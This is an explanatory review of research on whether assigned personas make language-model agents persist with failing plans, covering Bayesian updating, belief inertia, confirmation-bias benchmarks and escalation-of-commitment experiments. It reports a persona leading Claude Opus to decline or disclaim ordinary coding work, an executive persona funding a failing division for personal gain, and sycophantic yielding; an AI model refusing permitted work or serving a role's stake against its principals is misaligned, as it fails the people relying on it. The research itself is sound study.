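# Do assigned personas make language model agents cling to failing strategies?

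## What counts as clinging to a failing strategy

In work on large language models, a persona is a role, identity or temperament assigned to a model, usually in a few lines of text before the task. It can be as short as "You are an expert in math" or as long as several paragraphs of biography. The usual aim, according to *PerMix-RLVR* (2026), is to steer the model's knowledge, tone and style of response. People began doing this widely soon after ChatGPT's release. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) cites a popular Reddit guide from June 2023 that already told users to begin with "Act as a" and a role.

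Developers now give personas to agents as well as to chatbots. An agent runs in a loop, whereas a single call to a model takes a question and returns an answer. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that perceives its environment, keeps track of the state of its task, decides, acts, and adapts to feedback. In practice, ordinary software shows the model new observations, carries out the actions it picks, and stores what happened. For example, a trading agent reads the day's prices, places an order, learns the next day that the order lost 2%, and decides again with that loss in its record.

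Here, clinging means keeping a plan when the evidence and the agent's own aims favour leaving it. Keeping a plan for a long time is often right, so duration alone doesn't count as clinging. The agent's working thesis is its current belief about which plan will succeed and why, and disconfirming feedback is any result that makes that thesis less likely to be true. The persona text ("you are a decisive trader") is there before any results arrive and stays in place as disconfirming feedback accumulates, so it might make the agent keep its plan longer than it otherwise would.

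### Three neighbouring habits

Escalation of commitment is investing more in a failing course of action because of what one has already invested. The psychologist Barry Staw described it in 1976 with a business-investment experiment, which Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) later adapted for a language model in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*. Ungvarsky (2021), in *Escalation of commitment*, gives the example of a new shop that sells almost nothing. Some owners would try for a reasonable time and then close, but an owner who escalates would pay for advertising with credit cards and then take out a second mortgage. The money already spent is a sunk cost, which no later choice can recover, so it should not affect the next choice.

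Sycophancy is giving way to a user's or a peer's view because they hold it, without new evidence. Since a person's opinion can be some evidence, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, define the fault more narrowly as giving a user's bare assertion more weight than its support warrants. Sycophancy can keep an agent in a bad plan that the user loves, or push it out of a good one. In their tests, the models that gave way less to users were also more stubborn, revising less when a reliable source corrected them.

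Self-consistency here means a model's tendency to stay in line with its own earlier statements. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) isolated this tendency in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* by asking a model a question twice, with its first answer either visible or blanked out the second time. The model changed its answer less often when it could see the first one, but this effect vanished when the prompt attributed that answer to a different model. The finding matters for an agent in a loop because its own past choices are usually in its context.

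All three can produce the same transcript, in which the agent keeps buying. Experimenters can tell them apart by which change makes the behaviour stop. For sycophancy, *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) attributes the same opinion to the user, attributes it to an unnamed third party, or leaves it out, and counts as sycophantic only the extra shift that occurs when the opinion is the user's. For sunk cost, the experimenter deletes the sentence about past spending and leaves the prospects unchanged. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, did this with an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120B, under an agreeable persona, a disagreeable one and none. The sentence changed the rate of continuing by less than two percentage points in every condition. This is a clear null result but a narrow one, because the vignettes stated outright that continuing had poor prospects and that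 abandoning was cheaper, which left very little room for a persona to affect the decision.

### Ten rounds and two starting beliefs

Suppose an agent has a plan that wins 60% of rounds if its working thesis is true and 40% if the rival thesis is true. After ten rounds, it has won three and lost seven. How much should it still believe in the plan?

Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence ought to change a probability, answers this most simply in odds:

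new odds = old odds × (0.6 / 0.4)^wins × (0.4 / 0.6)^losses

Each win multiplies the odds on the thesis by 1.5, and each loss divides them by 1.5. Over ten rounds, three wins and seven losses amount to four net losses, which divide the odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5.06. For an agent that started at 80%, the odds fall from 4:1 to about 0.79:1, a belief of 44%. For an agent that started at 95%, they fall from 19:1 to about 3.75:1, a belief of 79%.

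If a win earns one unit, a loss costs one unit, and stopping costs nothing, playing on makes sense only while the thesis is more likely true than false. The first agent should stop because its chance of winning the next round is about 49%, and the second should play on because its chance is about 56%. Both have seen the same seven losses, so the second would look like the stubborn one to anyone who read only a log of their actions.

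We can calculate in advance how many losses an agent's initial confidence in a strategy can justify. If the agent starts out 80% confident, its belief should fall below 50% after four net losses, or after eight if it starts at 95%. If an agent that started at 95% is still playing the strategy after twelve net losses, its initial confidence no longer justifies continuing.

The losses count as evidence only because the two theses predict different rates of loss. If a plan to build up a customer base includes an expected year of losses, that year is no argument against the plan. Each loss is also money lost, but the formula includes it only as evidence.

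Clinging must also be judged by what the agent could know at the time. Shapira and colleagues judge a change of answer by the support available at that moment, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. A decision to keep a strategy should be judged the same way. If the first agent plays on at 44% and then wins six in a row, it was still clinging, even though it got lucky.

### Where a persona can enter

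In the example, a persona could change what the agent does by changing its starting belief, its aims, the weight it gives to evidence, or the rule that turns its belief into action. Only the last two changes count as clinging in the strict sense.

A persona can raise an agent's initial confidence in its plan. "You are a veteran with deep knowledge of this market" might move it from 80% to 95% before the first round. That is reasonable if the prompt also supplies real knowledge about the plan. If it supplies only the label, the agent is overconfident, since being called a veteran is no evidence about the plan. But the agent made that mistake before any result arrived, and its later decisions to stay follow correctly from its inflated starting belief. It still abandons the plan, though after eight net losses instead of four. This is better called overconfidence than clinging, even though the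 extra losses are just as real.

Whether an agent should continue also depends on its aims and tolerance for risk. If a loss matters twice as much as a win to the agent at 79%, it should now stop. If a win is worth two units instead of one to the agent at 44%, it should now play on. Neither has misread anything, which is why the definition of clinging refers to the agent's own aims. Barkett and colleagues wrote one persona, a finance executive, whose stock options depend on a struggling division. An agent that keeps funding that division may be serving the character sensibly while serving the company badly. That is a problem for the developer even if the agent isn't clinging, but the problem lies in the aims in the prompt.

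Giving evidence too little weight, however, is clinging. If a "steadfast" persona leads the agent to count every result at half strength, its confidence in the strategy falls from 80% to only 64% after the ten rounds, and it keeps playing when it should stop. If it discounts only the losses, it ends at about 77%. Discounting only losses is worse, because a run of evenly mixed results would raise the agent's confidence.

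An observer can look for this directly. Atwell and colleagues ask a model how probable a thesis is before it sees the evidence, how probable that evidence would be if the thesis were true and if it were false, and how probable the thesis is afterwards. The first three figures determine, by Bayes' rule, what the last should be. (By a model's "belief" they mean only the probability it states, whatever goes on inside it.) The observer doesn't need to know the right answer, so the check is useful for messy decisions. However, a persona could also distort the middle two figures, so that the model rates seven losses in ten as normal for a winning plan. The check would miss this error because the model's figures would still be consistent with each other.

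The last component is the rule an agent uses to turn belief into action. An agent that gives its thesis a 44% chance of being right, accepts the stakes as described and still continues is the clearest case of clinging, because its choice contradicts its own figures. A persona line such as "You finish what you start" could cause this without changing the agent's beliefs. A rule that delays leaving can also be reasonable, since switching plans may have its own disadvantages, or ten rounds may be too few to justify a change. Those reasons belong in the description of the stakes, where someone can check them.

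### Character and instruction

An agent with the line "You finish what you start" in its prompt may stick to a losing plan because it is following an instruction. That is a different finding from a persona producing persistence that nobody asked for. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) draws the underlying distinction between a pattern of behaviour that a model expresses and the system prompt (the standing text ahead of the conversation) that elicits it.

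The clearest example is a programming study. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) gave two models twelve coding tasks under biographical personas. One persona, Linnea, was a research librarian whose biography didn't mention code or tell the model to hedge or decline. Claude Opus 4.8 still included disclaimers such as "I'm a research librarian, not a software developer" in 55 of 60 responses, usually at the start, and 12 responses contained no code at all. Its average share of tests passed fell from 0.92 without a persona to 0.67. GPT-5.5, with the same biography, wrote the code and never disclaimed. The researchers counted these responses only after noticing the pattern, so the finding still needs a planned replication.

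Ron, a minimalist engineer in the same study, is a contrasting case. Opus wrote answers 30% shorter under his persona. But his biography mentions that his code is usually shorter than his teammates', so the results don't show whether the model generalized from his overall character or followed that sentence. Salomon and colleagues propose running the persona with and without the sentence in a later study. Bose has the same problem in a test of whether models go along with a group, where one persona is "comfortable disagreeing with others". Bose treats all the persona results as effects of particular sentences and makes no claim about traits.

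If an agent clings to a failing strategy because its prompt tells it to persist, the developer should be able to fix this by deleting that instruction. Clinging caused by an assigned persona may be harder to trace, because the prompt may contain no suspicious sentence and may be harmless on one model but harmful on another.

### Measuring the persona's share

Any such measurement needs a no-persona baseline, which is the same model on the same task with the persona text removed. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that some published work on personas lacked one. They also found that irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, could cut a model's performance by almost 30 percentage points. A careful experiment would therefore add a second control, a persona of similar length with no bearing on persistence, to test whether any extra text would have the same effect.

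Comparing how often the two agents stay is still not enough. Here are some invented figures, for a task where good and bad results are equally common:

| Agent | Stays after good results | Stays after bad results | Average | Bad minus good | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 80% | 40% | 60% | −40 points | |
| "Steady" persona | 95% | 55% | 75% | −40 points | 0 |
| "Loyal" persona | 80% | 70% | 75% | −10 points | +30 points |

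Both personas raise the average by the same 15 points. The steady agent is more inclined to stay whatever happens, and bad results move it exactly as much as they move the baseline. The loyal agent behaves like the baseline while things go well and then fails to react when they go badly. The column on the right separates them:

(staying after bad − staying after good, with the persona) − (staying after bad − staying after good, without it)

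Statisticians call this a difference in differences. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *THEATRON*, a benchmark of simulated stock trading, use a comparison of this form for a loss-averse persona, with the choice to "hold" as the outcome. (In their set-up "hold" means taking no position that day, so it is not the same as staying with a losing plan. Anyone borrowing the formula has to decide first what counts as staying.)

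The figure can mislead on its own. An agent that always stays, after good and bad results alike, scores +40 against this baseline, but so does an agent that always leaves, which isn't clinging at all. Studies therefore need to report the raw rate of staying after bad results alongside the difference. Such extremes do occur. When Bose tested whether a model is more willing to grant a costly request after receiving a favour, the agreeable persona complied every time and the disagreeable one almost never, whether or not they had received the favour, so the experiment measured only the effect of the persona. Wang and colleagues call the trading equivalent "action collapse", in which the model reduces a persona to one repeated action whatever the situation.

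In a live loop, an agent's earlier choices determine which results it sees. A bold persona may reach its "bad results" through larger or riskier bets than the baseline ever made, so the two agents are reacting to different histories. Giving both the same prepared record of wins and losses removes that problem but makes the task less natural. Even then, a positive difference doesn't show which of the four channels produced it, since a higher starting belief can also weaken the response to ten bad rounds. To find out, the experimenter has to ask the agent for its probability as the results come in, and continue the losses long enough that a merely confident agent would have abandoned the strategy.

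## How agents without a persona respond when a plan fails

A model with no persona already makes mistakes when evidence contradicts it, and a persona can only add to those mistakes or reduce them. Some agents act on an old belief immediately after reading that it is false. Some models abandon a sound answer because of advice no more accurate than a coin flip. The same model can make both kinds of mistake, depending on whether it can see its earlier answer and how the contrary evidence is presented.

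### Agents that read a result and ignore it

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, studied agents in simulated households and science labs where every action and observation is text. In their example, an agent that needs a knife sees one on the table, reasons that it still has to find one, and goes off to search. Ignoring an observation in this way was the main failure in unsuccessful runs on ALFWorld, a household benchmark, both for agents that had only a prompt and for those with further training.

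To track what the agents believed, the researchers added a yes-or-no question to the record of the run, such as whether the key is in the box, and compared the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as the next word. Because a question's wording alone can favour one answer, they also measured this difference without the record and subtracted it. They took these measurements at three points in 100 cases of neglect. Before acting, the agents favoured neither answer. After acting, but before seeing the result, they strongly held a false belief about what had happened. Reading the result moved that belief slightly towards the truth but left it wrong, and the next action followed from it. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia.

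In these cases, the agent expected its action to turn out a certain way and carried on as if it had. This wrong belief was only one step old, so it can't have come from a long investment in a plan. When the researchers added a correct description of the surroundings to the prompt, the agents' beliefs became correct and they completed more of the tasks. Inertia persisted in 95% of the cases even when the agent saw only the last two turns, which included the crucial observation, so an overlong record wasn't the cause either. The 95% covers only cases picked because the agent had already failed, so it isn't an estimate of how often agents ignore results.

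### Estimate, verify, update

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose gives the agent a short written statement of what it currently takes to be true, which replaces the long record of everything it has seen. After each action, the agent works through three steps:

1. Estimate: it writes down what it expected the action to produce.
2. Verify: it compares that with the actual observation and writes whether the two agree.
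3. Update: it rewrites its statement of what is true.

The agent then picks its next action based on the new statement. The agent looking for a knife would write that it expected an empty table but found a knife there, which contradicts its belief that the knife is still missing. It would then write in its new statement that the knife is on the table, and the obvious next action is to pick it up.

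In both the formulas and the prompts, the agent already has the observation when it writes down what it expected, so it could adjust the expectation to fit. This means the estimate isn't a forecast, despite its name. A stricter version would record the expectation before the agent acts.

The table gives success rates, in per cent, on tasks of a kind that the trained agents had not met in training.

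| Agent | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted to reason before each action | 47.6 → 49.8 | 12.8 → 13.6 | 57.8 → 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on expert examples | 50.7 → 56.7 | 20.0 → 34.4 | 13.7 → 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning | 70.8 → 79.1 | 24.8 → 36.0 | 52.8 → 70.8 |

Every figure rises, but the gains from prompting alone are small. On VirtualHome, DeepSeek completed one more task out of 125. Across all set-ups, the three-step procedure added about 3 points on average when it was only in the prompt and about 10 when the researchers trained the model to use it.

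The structure of the procedure seems to matter more than the extra thinking. When told to reflect several times on whether it had made a mistake, DeepSeek used more reasoning tokens (the units of text a model writes) than with the three steps and solved only 46.3% of the ALFWorld tasks. The procedure can also reduce computation. It cut the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's average total from 1,213 to 893 tokens per task, mainly because the statement is much shorter than the record it replaces.

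### Noticing bad news without acting on it

An agent in a simulated kitchen can check whether the knife is there by looking. Evidence against a plan is usually less direct, such as a new fact that turns out to be an exception to the general rule supporting the plan. For example, we expect a particular bird to fly because birds fly, until we learn that it is a penguin. Philosophers and logicians call such reasoning defeasible.

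*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses a program to generate conversations of this kind, with invented words such as "Kitylu" so that a model can't rely on remembered facts about penguins. Each conversation sets out some background rules and a hypothesis, then reveals one new fact at a time. After each fact, the model must answer whether the hypothesis holds (yes, no or unknown), and an algorithm computes the correct answer. In problems about general rules and their exceptions, the model must also answer whether the fact strengthened the hypothesis, weakened it or had no effect. A separate set of problems concerns properties that pass down a hierarchy of categories.

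The researchers tested nine models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. To measure bias, they took the turns where a model had just answered "yes" and subtracted its accuracy after defeating facts from its accuracy after supporting facts. The bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model configuration and problem type. GPT-5.1 was the extreme case, with a gap of 0.94 on problems about general rules, where it answered correctly after only 3.5% of defeating facts. Gemma-4-12B had a gap of only 0.08 on the same problems.

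Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the gap alone can't establish that. The right answer after a supporting fact is still "yes", so a program that always printed "yes" would get every supporting turn right and every defeating turn wrong, for the maximum gap of 1. A large gap shows that a model fails to switch from "yes". This might be because it favours evidence that supports its earlier answer, repeats itself, or handles exceptions poorly.

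The models answered one question about the hypothesis and another about how each fact affected it. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the hypothesis, yet got the hypothesis itself right on only 20.3% of those turns. For Llama-3.1-70B the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. This doesn't establish that the two models understood the evidence and refused to act on it. When the researchers reversed the order of the questions for several other models, most of them labelled far fewer facts correctly, so their correct labels had depended heavily on answering the question about the hypothesis first. Gemma-4-31B fell from 97.0% to 26.4%, and Qwen3-32B from 80.3% to 41.4%. For anyone monitoring an agent, a remark such as "this weakens my thesis" is therefore poor evidence that the agent is about to change its plan.

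A model can also fail on single turns without staying stuck on its first answer. When the correct answer changed during a conversation about general rules, GPT-5-mini kept its initial answer only 2% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-5.1 and 48% for Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning cut Qwen3-32B's gap on these problems from 0.67 to 0.01. But GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model, and its gap was 0.67, so reasoning before answering doesn't reliably remove the gap. An experiment on personas needs at least to use the same reasoning setting with and without the persona, because that setting alone can produce or remove a very large effect.

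### A score for entrenchment

Reasoning can also push a model further towards the view it started with. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to measure this without knowing the right answer. It relies on the fact that an agent that updates correctly by Bayes' rule can't predict which way its belief will move next, because if it expected to become more confident, it should be more confident already.

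The agent in the earlier example is 80% confident in the thesis behind its plan, which wins 60% of rounds if that thesis is true and 40% if the rival thesis is true. It therefore gives itself a 56% chance of winning the next round, which would raise its confidence to 85.7%, and a 44% chance of losing, which would lower it to 72.7%. The average of these two confidence levels, weighted by their chances, is exactly the 80% it started with.

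The score comes from fitting a straight line to many questions:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

M is the Martingale Score. It should be zero for a rational agent, because the agent's starting belief doesn't predict whether that belief will rise or fall. If M is positive, high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones tend to fall further.

If the agent counts evidence against its own view at half strength, a starting belief of 80% will average 81.7% after one round, and a starting belief of 20%, which favours the rival thesis, will average 18.3%. The agent's score is the slope of the line through these two cases when the average change in belief is plotted against the starting belief, or about 0.056.

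But an agent that ignores all evidence also scores zero, because its belief never changes, so the score can detect drift towards the agent's own leaning but not a refusal to update. The score also relies on the starting beliefs being about right on average. If they are too extreme, good evidence will pull them back towards the middle and push the score below zero.

He and colleagues tested six models on forecasting questions, debates from ChangeMyView (a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds) and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. A second model read each passage of reasoning and rated the belief it expressed. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. It averaged 0.04 for forecasting, 0.09 for paper review and 0.10 for ChangeMyView. At 0.10, a model that starts at 80% gains about three points more per reasoning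 step than one that starts at 50%.

Telling the models to think critically made little difference. Their average score was 0.072 with that instruction, 0.075 with no system prompt and 0.082 with an instruction to stick to their initial view, and these differences are well within the margins of error. In forecasting, scores further from zero were associated with less accurate predictions. The models received no outside evidence while they reasoned, so these results are relevant to how an agent thinks over its plan between rounds rather than how it responds to a loss.

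### The effect of a visible earlier answer

Several of these failures might all occur because the model's earlier output remains in its context. Kumaran and colleagues measured the strength of this influence by showing or hiding a model's first answer before asking again. In their main test, they asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, and in many trials they supplied advice, supposedly from another model, before the second answer. Over all trials, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and there was no advice, Gemma never changed its answer. Its confidence in those trials was on average 21 points higher than it should have been, even though it had received no new information.

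In an easy task about which of two numbers was even, the researchers presented a wrong answer as the model's own, and the model replaced it 74.5% of the time. So the model doesn't simply copy the answer it sees. It is much less likely to keep an answer that is obviously wrong, though failing plans are rarely that obvious.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* describes a similar effect in six open-weight models, which assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence. This might also help an agent review its own plan, though the experiments tested single answers rather than plans with many steps.

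Two further findings suggest how a persona could make this worse. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025) found that agents favoured their own past choices more when they perceived themselves to be in control. A line such as "you make the final decisions here" might therefore strengthen the bias without mentioning persistence. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports that chatbots tended, if anything, to become more overconfident after a task, even when they had done badly. A persona that adds confidence would therefore add to overconfidence that already tends to persist after poor performance.

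### Too stubborn and too ready to yield

The same Gemma model changed its answer far too readily when the advice contradicted it. Kumaran and colleagues told it how accurate the supposed adviser was, so the rational response can be calculated. With two options, a rational agent switches only if its confidence in its own answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy. The table compares this rule with what Gemma did when its first answer was hidden.

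| Adviser's stated accuracy | A rational agent switches if its confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Advice from an adviser who is right only half the time on a two-way question carries no information, so it shouldn't change a model's confidence. Gemma still usually dropped answers it was 70% confident in when such an adviser disagreed. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it by roughly the right amount. Ordinary sycophancy doesn't explain this pattern well, because a model that simply deferred to others should also give too much weight to their agreement.

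Gemma overreacts to opposing advice but also gains too much confidence in its first answer from seeing it, and these two errors partly cancel out. After opposing advice, it switched answers 85.0% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time when it was visible. Its final confidence in the first answer was on average 30 points too low when that answer was hidden, but only 9 points too high when it was visible. Even with the answer visible, Gemma overreacted to the advice by a factor of about two, but the boost from seeing its own answer more than offset this. A test that used only visible answers would have found slight overconfidence in the first answer and missed both of the larger errors.

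This complicates any claim that a persona makes an agent stubborn. If a persona leads an agent to write more about its plan, more of the agent's own words will be in its context when it next decides, and that alone could make it keep a failing plan longer. The type of bad news may also matter. Gemma overreacted to another model's opinion, whereas most models in the DERELAB tests underreacted to plain facts. Models may respond more strongly to an objection from someone else than to a bad result, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

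The point of view in the prompt also has a large effect. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, where one reply in each pair had changed the original poster's mind and the other hadn't. Eight models judged each reply, either as the poster or as an outside observer predicting the poster's reaction. All eight were more resistant as observers. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies as the poster and about 20% as an observer, although half of them had changed the poster's mind. Its overall error rate was nearly the same in both roles, at 46% and 47%, because it mostly accepted unsuccessful replies as the poster and mostly rejected successful ones as an observer.

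Chen and colleagues suggest that a model gives way more readily when an argument is addressed to it directly. The observers may also have assumed that people on the internet seldom change their minds, which is a belief about people rather than a sign of stubbornness. Playing the poster is already a thin persona, since it gives the model an identity and an opinion to defend. Models in that role gave in more often than observers did, though one might expect the role to make them give in less.

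### Motives that a plain model lacks

People also cling to plans because they want those plans to be right. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and experimenters can induce it with a few sentences. For example, people who think they will have to justify their party affiliation move closer to their party's position on an energy law.

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models without personas on the materials from four political studies of motivated reasoning. If the models had reacted as people do, ranking the conditions by average opinion would have given the same order for both. No model showed a strong match. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, the highest correlation was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law. Many models also declined to give opinions, and only three answered often enough to be compared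 on all four studies.

This doesn't show that models without a persona weigh arguments impartially. In the two studies that asked for ratings of the arguments, the models' opinions followed their own ratings less closely than people's opinions followed theirs. The set-up also gave the models little reason to favor a side. They had no earlier answer to defend, and a reminder about party affiliation is unlikely to affect a model that has no party.

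So the stubbornness that the other experiments found in models without a persona needn't involve any wish to be right, though a persona might add one. Pate and colleagues point to earlier work in which models assigned a political affiliation, or an occupation and a goal, showed something like motivated reasoning. But when they gave some of the models demographic profiles in one of the four studies, the results still didn't match the human ones. A demographic profile gives a model no personal stake in the answer, so a role whose income or career depends on the plan would be a much stronger test.

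## An executive whose career depends on a failing division

In August 2025, Barkett and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model, play an executive whose wealth and reputation depend on a declining division. The model gave that division more than two thirds of the budget on average. In an earlier task with a much less detailed role, it had given a failing division less than a quarter. Because the two tasks differ in much more than the persona, the contrast is not strong evidence that a persona can make a model cling to a failing strategy.

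### Staw's two investments

Both tasks derive from Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, in which business students played an executive at a company with falling profits. It had three steps:

1. The student reads ten years of figures for two divisions, Consumer Products and Industrial Products, and gives $10 million for research and development to one of them.
2. The story jumps ahead five years. Half the students learn that their division has returned to profit while the other has sunk further. The rest learn the opposite.
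3. The student divides another $20 million between the divisions in any proportion.

A second group skipped the first choice and learned that somebody else had made it.

*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had made the first choice put 64.8% of the new money (about $13.0 million) back into their division after bad results and 46.0% (about $9.2 million) after good ones. The difference was smaller among students who had inherited the choice.

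Staw's explanation was self-justification. People who feel responsible for a loss want their original decision to turn out right, and investing more gives it another chance to. This predicts that investors will put extra money into a failing division mainly when they picked it themselves. Someone who simply likes rescuing weak divisions would do so regardless of who picked them.

Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students couldn't work out which division would earn more from the new money, so either choice was defensible. The experiment therefore shows that responsibility changed the decision, but not that the 64.8% was a mistake.

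The human result is also less secure than its fame suggests. Armstrong and colleagues ran seven comparisons with 365 students, using Staw's case but asking about advertising or product design. All the students had made the first choice, and on average they reinvested 54.1% after bad results and 55.2% after good ones. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers gave Staw's text in Polish to another 365 people. They invested more in the division that was doing better, and who had chosen it made no detectable difference. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw. A language model that doesn't escalate on this task may therefore be behaving as many people do.

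### The model as investor and adviser

In their first study, Barkett and colleagues ran o4-mini through Staw's task 2,000 times, 500 in each of four conditions. In the high-responsibility conditions, the model chose the first division itself. It then read that senior management was watching closely and that its job depended on sound judgement. (Staw had used a milder method, asking students to write their names on each page.) In the low-responsibility conditions, the researchers picked the division at random, and the model played a newly hired executive whose predecessor had made that choice.

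The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first investment.

| Who made the first choice | After good results | After bad results | Bad minus good |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | $14.41m | $4.65m | −$9.76m |
| o4-mini's predecessor | $14.19m | $5.18m | −$9.01m |
| Staw's students | $9.2m | $13.0m | +$3.8m |

The model mostly followed the results. In the high-responsibility conditions, it withdrew slightly more money after bad results, the reverse of what self-justification predicts. The gap of $0.53 million is statistically reliable, but it is less than 3% of the budget and may not be an effect of responsibility. The threat to the executive's job appeared only in those conditions, so the threat may have made the model more cautious. And if o4-mini nearly always picked the same division when it had the choice, the two rows of the table compare different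 mixes of divisions.

The study made o4-mini a finance executive in every condition, so it has no baseline without a persona. It does show that a job title, responsibility for the first choice and a threat of dismissal were not enough, even together, to make this model favour a failing division. In the 500 runs that combined all three with bad results, the division never received more than $8 million.

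In the second study, o4-mini acted as a consultant to a vice-president who had already made the first investment. When the division was failing and the vice-president wanted to put more into it, the model agreed in none of 500 runs. The other results are hard to interpret. The model supported moving money out of a recovering division in 85.8% of runs, but out of a failing one in only 12.6%, which contradicts its own choices as an investor. Swapping the labels for good and bad results would resolve this contradiction but create another problem, because the model would then never have supported reinvesting in a recovering division. The overall 26% support for escalation doesn't clarify the results, because it also counts approvals of plans to move the money elsewhere.

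### Pairs that decide together

In the third study, two models were responsible for a failing division and exchanged three rounds of messages about it before deciding. In hierarchical pairs, a vice-president decided and an assistant only advised, while in peer pairs the two decided jointly. The hierarchical pairs escalated in 115 of 249 runs (46.2%) and the peers in 249 of 251 (99.2%).

The roles here describe authority rather than temperament, and they seem to matter a great deal. Both kinds of pair had the same number of rounds, so the length of the discussion can't explain the gap between them. Perhaps the peers were sycophantic and each gave way to the other's first suggestion, but then the first suggestion must nearly always have been to reinvest. That would be surprising, because when the model decided alone about a failing division it had picked itself, it never gave that division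 more than 40% of the money.

The published table also contains an error. Next to the escalation rates is a column for the average share of the money that went to Consumer Products. It gives 0.462 for hierarchical pairs and 0.992 for peers, which are the escalation rates again. If they were real shares, the average over all pairs would be

(249 × 0.462 + 251 × 0.992) / 500 = 0.728

The table gives 0.487. The 0.728 is the overall escalation rate (364 of 500 pairs), so somebody probably copied the rates into the wrong column.

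The counts of escalating pairs are more reliable. The reported chi-squared of 174.77 for the difference between the two kinds of pair does follow from 115 of 249 and 249 of 251. The accompanying text wrongly gives about 68 as the number of escalating pairs expected in each condition if hierarchy had no effect. The right number is about 182, and 68 is the expected number of pairs that did not escalate. But without correct shares for each condition, or a stated threshold for what counts as escalation, we can't tell how much more money the peers committed. The experiment needs to be rerun before anyone relies on the 99.2% escalation rate.

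### Twenty years behind one division

In the fourth study, Barkett and colleagues replaced the job title with a life story. In a long system message, they told o4-mini that it was a vice-president of finance who had championed one research division for over two decades. That division had been declining for some time while a competing division gained momentum. The executive's stock options depended on the declining division, and the executive also faced damage to their reputation, an insecure job, a divorce and a child's college fees. The model then divided $50 million between the two divisions in a single decision.

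Over 2,000 runs, the declining division received 68.95% on average, or about $34.5 million. It received at least 60% in 97.45% of runs.

Those 2,000 runs are less informative than a sample of that size would usually be. The lower quartile and the median are both 64.61%, while the upper quartile and the maximum are both 83.60%. At least half of the answers must therefore be one of two values, equivalent to $32.305 million and $41.8 million. A model would more naturally choose round amounts such as $30 million or $40 million, so it may have calculated these from figures in the prompt, or the software that extracted its answers may have introduced them. Even if the values are genuine, repeating one prompt 2,000 times mainly shows how consistently one model answers that prompt, and provides little evidence about answers to a prompt with a different executive or a reworded story.

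Barkett and colleagues compare the average with an even split of 50%, but an unbiased investor has no reason to split the money evenly when one division has better prospects. The right baseline is the same task without the life story, which they didn't run. The persona's effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the comparison with 50% suggests. If o4-mini gave the declining division 65% without the story, perhaps because a turnaround looked possible, the persona would have added about 4 points. If it gave 23%, as it did when it was responsible for a failing division in the first study, the persona would have added about 46. The first study makes a large effect more plausible, but its figures can't serve as the baseline because it used a different budget, history and set of instructions.

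The fourth study also dropped the half of Staw's design in which the division does well, so there is no way to tell an executive who ignores bad results from one who would favour the division however it performed. o4-mini also never made a first investment or saw its result. It read in a single message that it had supported the division for decades and that the division was declining. At most, this shows loyalty to a past described in the prompt, which is quite different from keeping a plan after one's own investment has failed.

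### Identity or pay

The stock options are a bigger problem for the inference, because they give the executive a selfish reason to fund the division. Suppose every dollar invested in the declining division returns 80 cents, every dollar invested in its rival returns $1.20, and the options pay the executive 1% of whatever the declining division returns. Moving $10 million from the rival to the declining division then costs the company $4 million and earns the executive $80,000. An executive who cares only about personal wealth should move all of it, even without being attached to the division or mistaken about its prospects.

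The investment serves the character's own aims, so that executive isn't clinging. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that human managers may also keep supporting a bad project because abandoning it would put a failure on their record.

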